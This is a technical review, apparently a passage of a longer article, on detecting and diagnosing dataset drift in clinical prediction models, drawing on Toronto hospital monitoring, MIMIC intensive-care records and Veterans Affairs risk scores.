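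Label shift is also a less natural assumption for predicting death than for diagnosing pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues associate it with predicting causes from their effects, such as inferring a disease from its symptoms. A death next week does not cause today's laboratory results; the underlying illness affects both. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly when an unobserved variable affects both inputs and outcome.

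### What a test on outputs misses

No label-free monitor can detect a pure real concept change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports an experimental check of this limit in which only the relationship between inputs and outcomes was changed. Every label-free measure monitored showed a difference of exactly zero in every time window.

A test on outputs also misses changes in inputs that the model ignores, and these changes can do harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a recorded marker that raises their risk of death from 10% to 30%, and a crude model that doesn't use the marker predicts 12% for everyone. If the share of patients with the marker rises to half, the death rate rises to 20%. This is virtual drift, because the risk with and without the marker hasn't changed. The model still predicts 12% for everyone, so the test detects nothing.

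In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found that tests on model outputs caught changes in disease prevalence better than tests on image features did. But the output tests caught fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women in chest X-ray data. With 250 mammogram examinations, they caught 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, whereas most tests on image features caught at least 80%.

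In a stricter test, described in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered a chest X-ray model's internal representation of its images in directions that the final layer cancels out, so all 18 outputs stayed the same. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. The output monitor was arguably more useful here, because the predictions had not changed. Output measures also better predicted increases in the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. However, the representation monitor better predicted losses in AUROC, the main measure in the Toronto study.

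### What the monitor detected

Subasri and colleagues started from known events and known differences between patients, rather than waiting for alarms and then looking for causes. They split the data accordingly and checked whether the outputs differed. The monitor detected shifts between age groups and for patients who came from nursing homes or acute care institutions, but none between men and women.

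Three of the events concerned laboratory tests. At one hospital, the monitor detected shifts after changes in the number of tests for brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a marker of heart failure, and for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. One sentence in the paper dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018, but the next implies the reverse. A new testing policy can cause mixed drift, as in the earlier example of routine lactate tests, but a hospital might also order fewer BNP tests because fewer patients have heart trouble.

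The third event came in February 2015, when two hospitals upgraded to a high-sensitivity assay for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The monitor detected no shift, which is weak evidence that the upgrade was harmless. The model may have relied little on troponin, or the same recorded value may have come to imply a different risk, which a test of the model's outputs cannot reveal.

Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the other way round, which the researchers describe as a one-way shift. The difference in patient mix is the same in both directions, and so is the MMD between two given samples. The two directions differ in the model that produces the outputs, because the researchers trained a new one on the source data for each experiment. The community model apparently responded to inputs that differed between the two settings, while the academic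 model did not. The researchers suggest that nursing-home patients contributed to the shift. By the ratios in their patient table, such patients were about 1.8 times as common in the community hospitals' data.

The monitor found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but the rolling window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling a brief disturbance with quieter months can easily hide it. Detection also depends on the choice of data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, which also runs two of the seven hospitals, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Their test on images and model outputs together detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the X-ray model's AUROC barely changed.

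Kore and colleagues also showed that detecting a shift depends heavily on sample size. When they artificially raised the proportion of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a p-value below 0.1, while samples of 4,000 gave one below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. The Toronto findings of no shift, for sex, troponin and the pandemic as a whole, therefore deserve less confidence than the findings of a shift.

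### Which patients the model served worse

The researchers then used the recorded deaths to check whether the detected shifts had worsened the model's performance. They report drops in AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), or both. AUPRC summarises the share of flagged patients who die, across alert thresholds.

| Change | Patients | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
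| BNP and D-dimer testing | Respiratory disease | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| BNP testing | Nervous system disease | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| BNP testing | Mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| D-dimer testing | Digestive disease | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| D-dimer testing | Cancers and other neoplasms | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| D-dimer testing | Circulatory disease | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Community model in academic hospitals | Aged 65 or over | −0.05 | −0.02 |
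| Community model in academic hospitals | Younger patients | +0.07 | −0.26 |

A fall of 0.26 would leave a good model only somewhat better than guessing. It is odd that a change in a heart-failure test would reduce performance most in patients with neurological and mental disorders, and chance may be part of the explanation. The study's standard errors come from five training runs with different random starting weights, so they do not capture variation in which patients were in each group. Some groups may have been very small. The patient table gives the number of patients before each laboratory change as a multiple of the number after it, and many of the multiples for diagnosis groups are values such as 30.00, 20.60 and 15.40, as would be expected if few patients were counted after the change.

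The losses in performance do not show the type of drift either. Even if the risk for patients with the same readings has not changed, AUROC can fall because the patients in a group have become more alike, and AUPRC falls when deaths become rarer. Rarer deaths could explain the much lower AUPRC among younger patients in academic hospitals, whose AUROC was higher.

### Updating the model after an alarm

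For the updating experiment, Subasri and colleagues replayed March 2019 to August 2020 one day at a time. They compared a locked model with models updated at fixed intervals and models updated when the monitor raised an alarm. After an alarm, the update used either the most recent 7 to 270 days of data or all the data collected so far.

Drift-triggered updates did better than fixed-interval ones. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, an alarm threshold of p < .01 and a test on 1,000 encounters. The paper also reports that updating every 120 days worked best, but its methods section lists only intervals of 7 to 60 days, and it doesn't explain how a fixed interval fits with a drift trigger. It describes no separate tuning period, so the researchers may have chosen these settings on the same 18 months of data they used to measure the benefit. If so, the benefit would look larger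 than a hospital should expect. Later trials need to test whether drift-triggered updates also do better in other settings.

Only the trigger worked without outcome labels; each update required data on which patients had died. The researchers chose 60 days partly to allow for delays in obtaining and reporting outcomes. In a sudden epidemic, patients from the most recent two weeks are the most informative, but their 14-day outcomes are still incomplete.

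Training for longer on the new data made the model worse. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in a small sample, and to catastrophic forgetting, where a neural network loses what it learned from old data while training on new data. If forgetting was the main cause, the decline is a clue to the type of drift. Forgetting relationships that no longer hold should do little harm, so the decline would suggest that much of what the model learned from 2010 to 2018 was still true. Overfitting could cause the same decline whatever the type of drift.

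Updating on all encounters also worked better than updating only on those the model predicted correctly or only on those it predicted would end in death. This makes sense because keeping only the correct predictions discards the cases that show where the old model is wrong.

### The reported gain of 0.44

In the study's main result, drift-triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over the locked model during the pandemic (SD 0.02, p = .007). This is hard to believe as an absolute difference, because the AUROC cannot exceed 1 and the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is close to chance. The study gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main diagnosis groups it highlights, in test data from 2019 and 2020. A locked model at 0.80 could gain at most 0.20.

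The article doesn't explain the number. It could be a misprint for 0.04, which would be in line with the study's reported gains of 0.04 to 0.05 from training on several hospitals' data. It could be a relative improvement, although a 44% gain would require the locked model's AUROC to be below 0.70. It could also come from a few 14-day windows with so few deaths that the AUROC was very unstable, but the figure caption refers to averages over whole periods. The p-value supports the claim that the updated model did better, but not any particular size of improvement, because it comes from a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores.

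### Whether anyone knew the type of drift

The monitor did not identify the type of drift, and the researchers do not claim that it did. They knew about the laboratory changes and the pandemic from other sources. Their success with updating the model doesn't show which type occurred, because new labelled data can help after either a real concept change or virtual drift into a region where the old model fitted poorly. It can also help without any drift, by giving the model more examples.

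A real gain in AUROC slightly narrows the possible explanations. Pure label shift does not harm a well-fitted model's ranking of patients, so the updates must have improved the ranking by correcting for something else, such as a poor original fit or a change in how readings relate to death.

Training on all seven hospitals improved the average AUROC by 0.04 in both academic and community hospitals. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on increasing amounts of community data, it got steadily worse at academic hospitals. One possible explanation is that the same readings imply different risks in the two settings. Another is catastrophic forgetting, which can happen even if the readings imply the same risks in both.

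Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method for identifying the type of shift without outcome labels. It estimates the new outcome rate under the label-shift assumption, resamples the old cases to match that rate, and compares them with the new cases again. If the difference in image features disappears, the method reports a prevalence shift. If the difference remains, it reports a covariate shift, or a mixture of the two if resampling removed a difference in the model's outputs. The method distinguished these shifts well in experiments on X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, where a new scanner alters images in ways that a change in disease rates could not.

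With less detailed data, as in the lactate example, the method can misclassify virtual drift as a prevalence shift. When virtual drift raises the high-lactate share to 50%, the method estimates an outcome rate of 69%. Resampling the old patients to that rate gives a high-lactate share of exactly 50%, so no difference remains and the method reports a prevalence shift. Hospital records contain far more than a single lactate reading, but the method has no category for other changes in P(Y|X), so the Toronto researchers could not have used it to tell whether the risks themselves had changed.

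The Toronto researchers could have learned more by using outcome labels. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling only the new cases that look least like the old ones, which they found takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the total sample. A radiologist can label an X-ray the same day, but whether a patient dies within 14 days may not be known until those days have passed. By the time of each update, however, the Toronto researchers had 60 days of recorded deaths. They could have compared death rates before and after the alarm among patients with the same model score, and then among patients with similar readings. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a rise in risk from 10% to 15% within one band of scores takes nearly 700 patients from each period. The seven hospitals together averaged about 2,200 patients every 60 days, enough for such a comparison in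 two or three broad bands.

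## Boston intensive-care records across two decades of change

Recorded outcomes could have helped the Toronto researchers identify the type of drift. But the type has been hard to identify even in intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which include the outcome of every stay. The hospital shares these records with approved researchers through a database called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, and version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022.

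### The 2008 change of record system

In 2008 the hospital replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. MIMIC-III identifies each kind of measurement by an item number, and the new system used new numbers. Heart rate went from item 211 to item 220045. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of white blood cell count, which went from items 861, 1127 and 1542 to item 220546.

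Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect on prediction models. For 21,877 patients, they used the first 24 hours of the first intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. The inputs were hourly records of 181 laboratory results and vital signs, plus demographic details. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. They then repeated the experiment after experts grouped the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts, so that items 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate".

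| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Largest fall, raw items | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a recurrent network that models missing values) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

The largest fall is the gap between the first test year and the worst later one. Most of the random forest's fall of 0.29 must come from the way the data were coded, because the raw and grouped versions describe the same patients in the same years. Without that comparison, the fall could have meant only that later patients were harder to rank. With yearly retraining, only the GRU-D model began to recover, after about two years of data from the new system. Automatically grouping items by their text descriptions helped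 logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

### Why a new code can look like either type

The same switch counts as virtual drift, mixed drift or no drift, depending on how an analyst lays out the inputs.

Suppose the table has a column for each item number. Column 211 is full before the switch and empty afterwards, while column 220045 is the reverse. No record from one period resembles any from the other, so the two periods share no support and nobody can compare their risks. Under the convention of Cossu and colleagues, this is expansionary virtual drift.

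A model fitted before 2008 in effect uses only column 211, because column 220045 was always empty in its training data. Suppose that 5% of the old patients had no heart rate recorded in column 211, perhaps because staff were busy resuscitating them, and that 20% of these patients died, compared with 6.7% of the rest. Overall mortality is then about 7.4%, the actual rate in the study. After the switch, column 211 is empty for every patient, and 7.4% of them die. Mortality among patients with an empty column 211 has fallen from 20% to 7.4%, which is a real concept change. Empty values in that column have also become much more common, so the drift is mixed.

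Once an expert who knows that codes 211 and 220045 both mean heart rate has merged the two columns, there may be no drift at all. No drift statistic could have supplied that knowledge. All three descriptions are correct for their own inputs, but only the merged table points to the easy fix, which is to translate the codes and keep the model.

The code used to record an outcome can also change. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, describe laboratories that switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function, mostly between 2017 and 2018. A model that predicted low results under the old formula then seemed wrong, because the same patients' low results were now recorded under another name. When the researchers merged the six versions of the outcome, models from 2017 and 2018 both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 data.

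### Four prediction tasks from 2008 to 2019

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used only MetaVision records from MIMIC-IV, so the record system did not change during the period they studied. Their neural networks used four hours of each patient's intensive-care stay as the starting point for predicting death within seven days, a stay of more than three further days, invasive ventilation within 24 hours, and sepsis within seven days. They grouped patients into 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. To measure drift, they tested a model trained on 2008–2010 patients on each later group and compared it with a model trained on that group's own period.

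Drift was larger for sepsis and long stays than for death and ventilation. The largest drop was 0.090 AUROC, for sepsis in 2017–2019. The researchers also calculated what this would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, and specificity is the share without sepsis whom it does not flag.

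| Training years | Test years | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 4 | 23 |

The first two rows rule out pure label shift, which would leave both sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The 2017–2019 test set contained about 1,070 patients, of whom about 114 had sepsis. With so few cases, the fall in sensitivity could be chance. But the fall in specificity is more than three times its standard error, so something other than the sepsis rate changed.

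The change could still have been virtual drift. Suppose patients have risks of 2%, 8%, 12% or 40%, and a model that predicts these risks exactly flags the last two groups. If 80% of patients are in the lowest and highest groups, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 60%. If 80% are instead in the two middle groups, sensitivity falls to 72% and specificity to 53%, even though the risk in each group has not changed.

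In the last two rows, the model trained through 2016 surprisingly caught more sepsis at the 10% threshold than the model trained on 2017–2019, although it also raised more false alarms. The amount of training data may be one reason. By the study's splitting rules, the model trained through 2016 had about 12,100 patients to learn from, the 2017–2019 model about 5,000 and the 2008–2010 model about 3,800. Some of the apparent benefit of newer data may therefore come from larger training sets.

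Guo and colleagues did not investigate why some tasks drifted more than others, which they call "beyond the scope of this work".

Models do not always perform worse on later patients. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, trained a network on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2016 to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.878 on held-out patients from those years, 0.900 on patients from 2017–2019 and 0.896 on patients from 2020–2022. Mortality rose from 13.1% in the training data to 15.1% in the last group, which overlaps the COVID-19 pandemic. This was an increase of about 0.17 in log-odds, yet after recalibration on the older data alone, average predictions stayed within 0.05 of the observed outcomes on the same scale. Changes in the inputs therefore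 accounted for most of the extra deaths, as they would under virtual drift. However, the average could hide increases in risk for some patients that were offset by decreases for others, and without a model trained on the later patients, we cannot tell whether retraining would have improved the predictions.

### What a gain from retraining proves

Comparing an old and a new model on the same new patients is the most direct use of labelled data in these studies, and the algebra shows what it can establish. Let p be the true current risk given a patient's inputs and f a model's prediction. The model's expected Brier score is

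E[p(1 − p)] + E[(p − f)²]

The first term measures how unpredictable the patients are. It is the same for both models, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

gain from retraining = E[(p − f_old)²] − E[(p − f_new)²]

If the relationship has not changed and the old model was right about the kinds of patient who now appear, the first part of the gain is zero and retraining cannot help. In the lactate example, the gain is zero after the move to an even mix and 0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.125² = 0.011 after the real concept change.

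A poor fit can produce a gain of the same size. The earlier crude model predicted 40% for everyone with high lactate, although some of these patients had a 30% risk and others a 70% risk. If the two kinds of patient become equally common, retraining raises the prediction to 50%. The average squared error among high-lactate patients then falls from 0.05 to 0.04, a gain of 0.01, although nobody's risk has changed. A large gain therefore points to real concept change only if the old model fitted well, the two periods share support and the codes still mean the same thing.

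A small gain from retraining can also mislead, especially when measured by AUROC. After the real concept change in the lactate example, both the old and the new model rank high-lactate patients above low-lactate patients. Both have an AUROC of 0.67, so retraining appears to achieve nothing, even though every risk the old model predicts is wrong.

Ji and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal test and applied it to 1,010 prediction tasks in US insurance claims from 2015 to 2020. They counted a task as shifted if a model trained on the current year had a significantly higher AUROC, by more than 0.01, than one trained on the year before. They found 98 shifted tasks, 62 of them in 2020. The more common method, checking whether the old model's score fell from one year to the next, flagged 72 tasks. In 35 of those, the new model did not pass the first test, so the later patients may have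 been harder to predict or the fall may have been noise. The common method also missed 61 of the 98 shifted tasks.

The test detects outdated models but does not identify the type of drift. Before 2020, 32 of the 36 shifted tasks concerned laboratory results, and some of those shifts came from changes in recording, such as the new kidney formula. To identify real concept change, the researchers had to investigate further. In 2019, for example, the share of heart-failure patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, while the overall rate fell only from 0.52% to 0.35%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Medicare's earlier decision to stop paying for such consultations. The gain from retraining helped them decide where to look, but the evidence for real concept change came from the rates within a patient group and a known change of policy.

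The Boston sepsis result has no such supporting evidence. Real concept change is a plausible explanation, but so is a change in diagnosis and procedure codes. US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10) in October 2015, and Guo and colleagues' inputs included diagnoses and procedures from earlier admissions. They selected inputs using only the training data, so the 2008–2010 model had no input for any code the hospital introduced later. The study does not report three checks that would have narrowed the possibilities: training the old and new models on equal numbers of patients, testing the new model on the old patients, and comparing sepsis rates at the same predicted risk. It also does not formally estimate how much of the loss came from each type of drift.

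### Why aligning the inputs did not help

Guo and colleagues mainly wanted to find training methods that would prevent the loss. Domain generalisation trains a model on data from several past periods so that it should also work in a period outside those data. Unsupervised domain adaptation adds unlabelled records from the new period, in this case up to 1,500.

Most of the methods they tested work by alignment. A network converts the inputs X into an internal representation Z, and a final layer predicts the outcome from Z. Training penalises the network if the distribution of Z differs between periods. CORAL measures this difference by comparing means and covariances. Adversarial learning trains a second network to predict which period a record came from and penalises the first network when those predictions are accurate.

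Alignment makes P(Z) match across periods, but the model learns how Z relates to the outcome only from the old period's labels. If P(Y|X) has changed, the model applies outdated risks to new patients, and unlabelled records can't be used to correct them. Alignment needs a stable P(Y|X), but that is not enough. When the high-lactate share rises from 20% to 50%, the outcome rate rises from 12% to 22.5% with no change in risk within either lactate group. A model whose representation has the same distribution in both periods must give the same average prediction in both, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. Alignment suits differences unrelated to risk, such as a heart rate stored under a new number, but Guo and colleagues' data did not include the 2008 switch.

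None of the methods made much difference. For sepsis, adversarial learning gave a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.68, compared with 0.76 and 0.68 for ordinary training on the same years. Tuning tended to choose penalties too weak to affect the model much, and stronger ones did not help. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) also found in *Wild-Time* that methods of this kind brought no substantial improvement over standard training on a benchmark that includes death and readmission in MIMIC-IV. This failure does not identify the type of drift, because it would be expected both after a real concept change and after virtual drift that ordinary training already handled as well as the data allowed.

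A method that uses some current labels has done better. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predicted suicide attempts among mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, also in Boston. Their method blends models from past years with a model fitted to the current year, keeps the blends that still work on held-out current patients, and chooses the model with the smallest worst-case error across them. When tested on 2020 patients, models built this way for earlier years had an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.846 for models trained on all data pooled up to the same years. The cause of model ageing is hard to isolate here too, because the researchers identified suicide attempts from ICD codes, so the switch to ICD-10 changed the label along with the inputs.

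### A map of the shifts

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, asked whether they could tell from the data alone when models would start to fail. They used 239,246 admissions in MIMIC-IV, with patient characteristics and diagnosis and procedure codes as inputs. To reduce the effect of the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, they grouped the codes into broad chapters. They then estimated the distribution of the inputs in each year and plotted each year as a point, with similar years close together. The years formed two clusters, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019.

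Separately, the researchers trained a model to predict death in hospital on each year's data and tested it on every other year. Models generally did better on years from the same side of the coding change as their training data. When they clustered the years by model performance, the split nearly matched the one in the data, and Fisher's exact test gave p-values below 0.05 for almost every measure.

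For the random forest's sensitivity, the performance clusters were 2008–2013 and 2014–2019, which differ from the data clusters by one year. Testing the agreement between these two splits of the 12 years gives p = 0.015. This overstates the evidence, because the test treats the years as independent when neighbouring years resemble each other. Any two quantities that drift steadily over the period would tend to split near the middle and pass the same test, whether or not one affects the other.

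Fernández-Narro and colleagues also report a "genuine concept shift", because the death rate associated with certain code chapters changed. This part of the analysis requires labels, in the form of recorded deaths, and examines one chapter at a time, averaging over patients' other characteristics. The chapters include procedures such as "Extracorporeal or systemic assistance", which became more common after the switch to ICD-10, and the researchers suggest that ICD-10 moved procedures from one chapter to another. If a chapter now contains different procedures, its death rate can change while the risk of each procedure stays the same. As with item 211, the recorded relationship has changed, but perhaps only because the coding system did.

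### What shifted dates hide

Knowing exactly when performance fell would help to separate these explanations, since a fall that began in October 2015 would point to the new codes. MIMIC does not include the true dates because it shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. In MIMIC-III, the shifted dates fall between 2100 and 2200. The shift preserves the order of events within one patient's record but not the order of different patients.

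Most researchers could not detect drift in MIMIC-III because they did not have the true years of care. They split patients at random, so their models were trained partly on care delivered later than the care they were tested on. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years under a restricted agreement. They found that a random forest on raw items scored 0.82 under a random split but averaged 0.76 when tested on future years.

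MIMIC-IV places each patient in a three-year group, which is enough to show that something changed but not how fast. If the sepsis model's AUROC had fallen by 0.09 overnight in October 2015, the decline would look gradual. Only 15 of the 36 months in the 2014–2016 group come after that date, so that group would show a fall of roughly 0.04, and the 2017–2019 group would show the full 0.09. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how quickly performance deteriorated.

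Fernández-Narro and colleagues used a method from Yao and colleagues to assign each admission to a single year, but any assigned year may be off by one. This possible error is why they placed the coding change in 2014 rather than 2015, and they warn that the method may have made the break look sharper than it was. Their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with three-year groups, but they could not use those groups to separate the effect of the new codes from that of anything else that changed at the hospital between 2014 and 2016.

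## Tracing the sources of drift in Veterans Affairs risk models

Records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) include the year of every admission, so researchers can date a decline in model performance that most users of MIMIC can place only within a three-year group. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used common regression and machine-learning methods to build seven models that predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital. They built the models on 2003 admissions to VA hospitals nationwide and tested each one on the next nine years of admissions.

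### Good ranking, growing overestimates

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that all seven models maintained their discrimination, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75 throughout. Over the same years, the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk, which monitoring the AUROC alone would not have revealed. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have been 24% too high by 2012.

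Davis and colleagues compared this drift with changes in the outcome rate, the patient mix, and how strongly each predictor was associated with kidney injury. Patient mix corresponds to P(X), and the associations belong to P(Y|X). They found that changes in the outcome rate were strongly linked to the growing overestimates, while changes in the associations coincided with differences in drift between the models.

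The link with the outcome rate is close to arithmetic. If average predictions hardly move and the outcome becomes rarer, the predictions must become too high. Nor is the outcome rate a separate cause, since it follows from the other two:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y|X=x) P(X=x), summed over the values x.

The hospitals' patients seem to have become sicker. Van Calster and colleagues note that age at admission rose, as did the use of various medications and the proportion of patients with a history of cancer or diabetes. Such patients should have more kidney injury, yet the rate fell and the model overestimated risk. Admitting more low-risk patients would not explain the overestimate, because a well-fitted model's average prediction would have fallen along with the rate. Most likely, the risk for patients with the same inputs fell, through better care or a change in how hospitals detected and recorded the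 condition. That would be real concept change, although a poorly fitted model could produce some of the same pattern.

A heart-surgery example from Van Calster and colleagues is easier to follow because it includes the average predictions. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death in hospital after cardiac surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its predictions implied that surgeons were operating on riskier patients, yet a smaller share of them died. Virtual drift could explain this only if the model were badly wrong about the kinds of patient who became more common. Improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare are a simpler explanation. They may also have made surgeons more willing to take on risky patients, which would make the drift mixed. The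 AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

### Why some kinds of model drifted less

The overestimates grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Those two models also stayed well calibrated over wider ranges of predicted risk, which covered more of the admissions. Davis and colleagues link these differences to the changing associations.

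This is slightly puzzling because nobody updated the models after 2003, so the random forest had no more information about later changes in risk than the regressions did. It may have relied less on the inputs whose meaning changed. It may also have fitted the 2003 data better, in which case part of the regressions' drift came from changes in patient mix.

Suppose patients with neither of two conditions have a 5% risk of kidney injury, and patients with one or both have a 10% risk. A logistic regression without an interaction term multiplies the odds by a fixed factor for each condition. If few patients had both conditions in 2003, the model would predict a risk of about 19% for them, nearly twice the true figure, but this error would hardly affect the average prediction. As patients with both conditions became common, the average overestimate would grow even though nobody's risk had changed.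 A random forest with enough examples of these patients could learn the correct 10%.

A second VA task provides evidence that patient mix can affect some model families more than others. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) describes seven models that predict death within 30 days, built on 2006 admissions and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compares the two tasks. For mortality, the random forest, the neural network and one regression were less susceptible to calibration drift caused by patient mix. That regression, which used an L2 penalty to shrink its weights towards zero, drifted about as little as the random forest.

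A growing gap between a regression and a random forest does not identify the type of drift. The gap coincided with changing associations for kidney injury and with a changing case mix for mortality. Both tasks came from the same hospital system in overlapping years, so a hospital cannot diagnose drift once and apply the answer to all its models.

### Following the calibration curve

Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues at Vanderbilt later built a detector that monitors calibration directly by continuously comparing predictions with outcomes as they become available (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2020). The researchers wanted an alternative to updating on a fixed schedule, which had proved inefficient and sometimes harmful in earlier work.

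A calibration curve c(p) gives the observed outcome rate among patients for whom the model predicts a risk of p. For a perfectly calibrated model, c(p) = p. The detector keeps a running estimate of this curve and adjusts it slightly after each outcome, a procedure called online stochastic gradient descent. In a simple version, the curve might have the form

logit c(p) = a + b logit(p)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, and a = 0 and b = 1 mean perfect calibration. After each patient, a moves by a small step multiplied by y − c(p), where y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. With a step of 0.01, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% and no kidney injury lowers a by 0.002. One such patient means little, but a long run in which outcomes are rarer than predicted pulls the whole curve down.

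The distance between each prediction and the current curve is that prediction's calibration error. The detector keeps recent errors in a window of adjustable length and looks for a point after which they are larger than chance would explain, compared with the earlier ones. Suppose the window holds 1,000 patients, with an average error of 0.01 in the first 700 and 0.03 in the last 300. If the difference is large enough, the detector raises an alarm and drops the first 700, leaving the last 300 as the suggested data for updating the model. The Toronto researchers, by contrast, had to choose the length of their updating window by trial and error.

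Calibration is better evidence about P(Y|X) than AUROC or alert counts, because a model with correct risks stays calibrated under virtual drift. But a crude model may lose calibration without any real concept change. The earlier model that predicted 40% for every high-lactate patient would set off this detector when very high values became more common.

The suggested window also leaves out every patient before the break. This does little harm to recalibration, because estimating one or two parameters doesn't take many patients, but refitting a whole model on 300 patients could do more harm than the drift.

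### The CAN score

The VA's Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates the chance that a veteran in primary care will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The VA recalculates it weekly for more than five million people. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied version 2.5, a logistic regression that the VA trained on 2016 data and put into use in January 2019. They applied its original weights to every veteran's records each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked outcomes the following March. This gave nearly 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people.

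The score is a percentile from 0 to 99, and several VA offices treat veterans who score 90 or above as high-risk. Between the first and last years, the share of these veterans who had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, or 18,288 more people flagged in error. The AUROC was stable, but the model became miscalibrated in the highest-risk deciles.

The following table uses the study's yearly figures. The ratio in the fourth column is the observed rate divided by the average prediction.

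| December of | Average predicted risk | Observed outcome rate | Observed / predicted | Flagged veterans with the outcome | Outcomes among flagged veterans, as share of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 1.02 | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.02 | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1.00 | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 0.80 | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.80 | 14.3% | 48% |

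Because the score is a percentile, it flags 10% of veterans every year, however many are at risk. The share of flagged veterans who have the outcome therefore equals sensitivity × outcome rate ÷ 10%. If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 level, the fall in the outcome rate alone would have reduced that share to about 14.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole drop. It also explains the extra false positives, because every flagged veteran who does not have the outcome is a false positive.

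The outcome rate fell, but average predicted risk was the same in 2016 and 2020, so changes in the inputs, as the model weighs them, do not explain the drop in hospitalisations and deaths. This suggests that risk fell among patients with the same inputs. Label shift is one form this could take, and rounded figures cannot rule it out because it would have lowered the average prediction by only about 0.1 percentage points. Virtual drift also remains possible if the model misestimated risk for the groups that grew.

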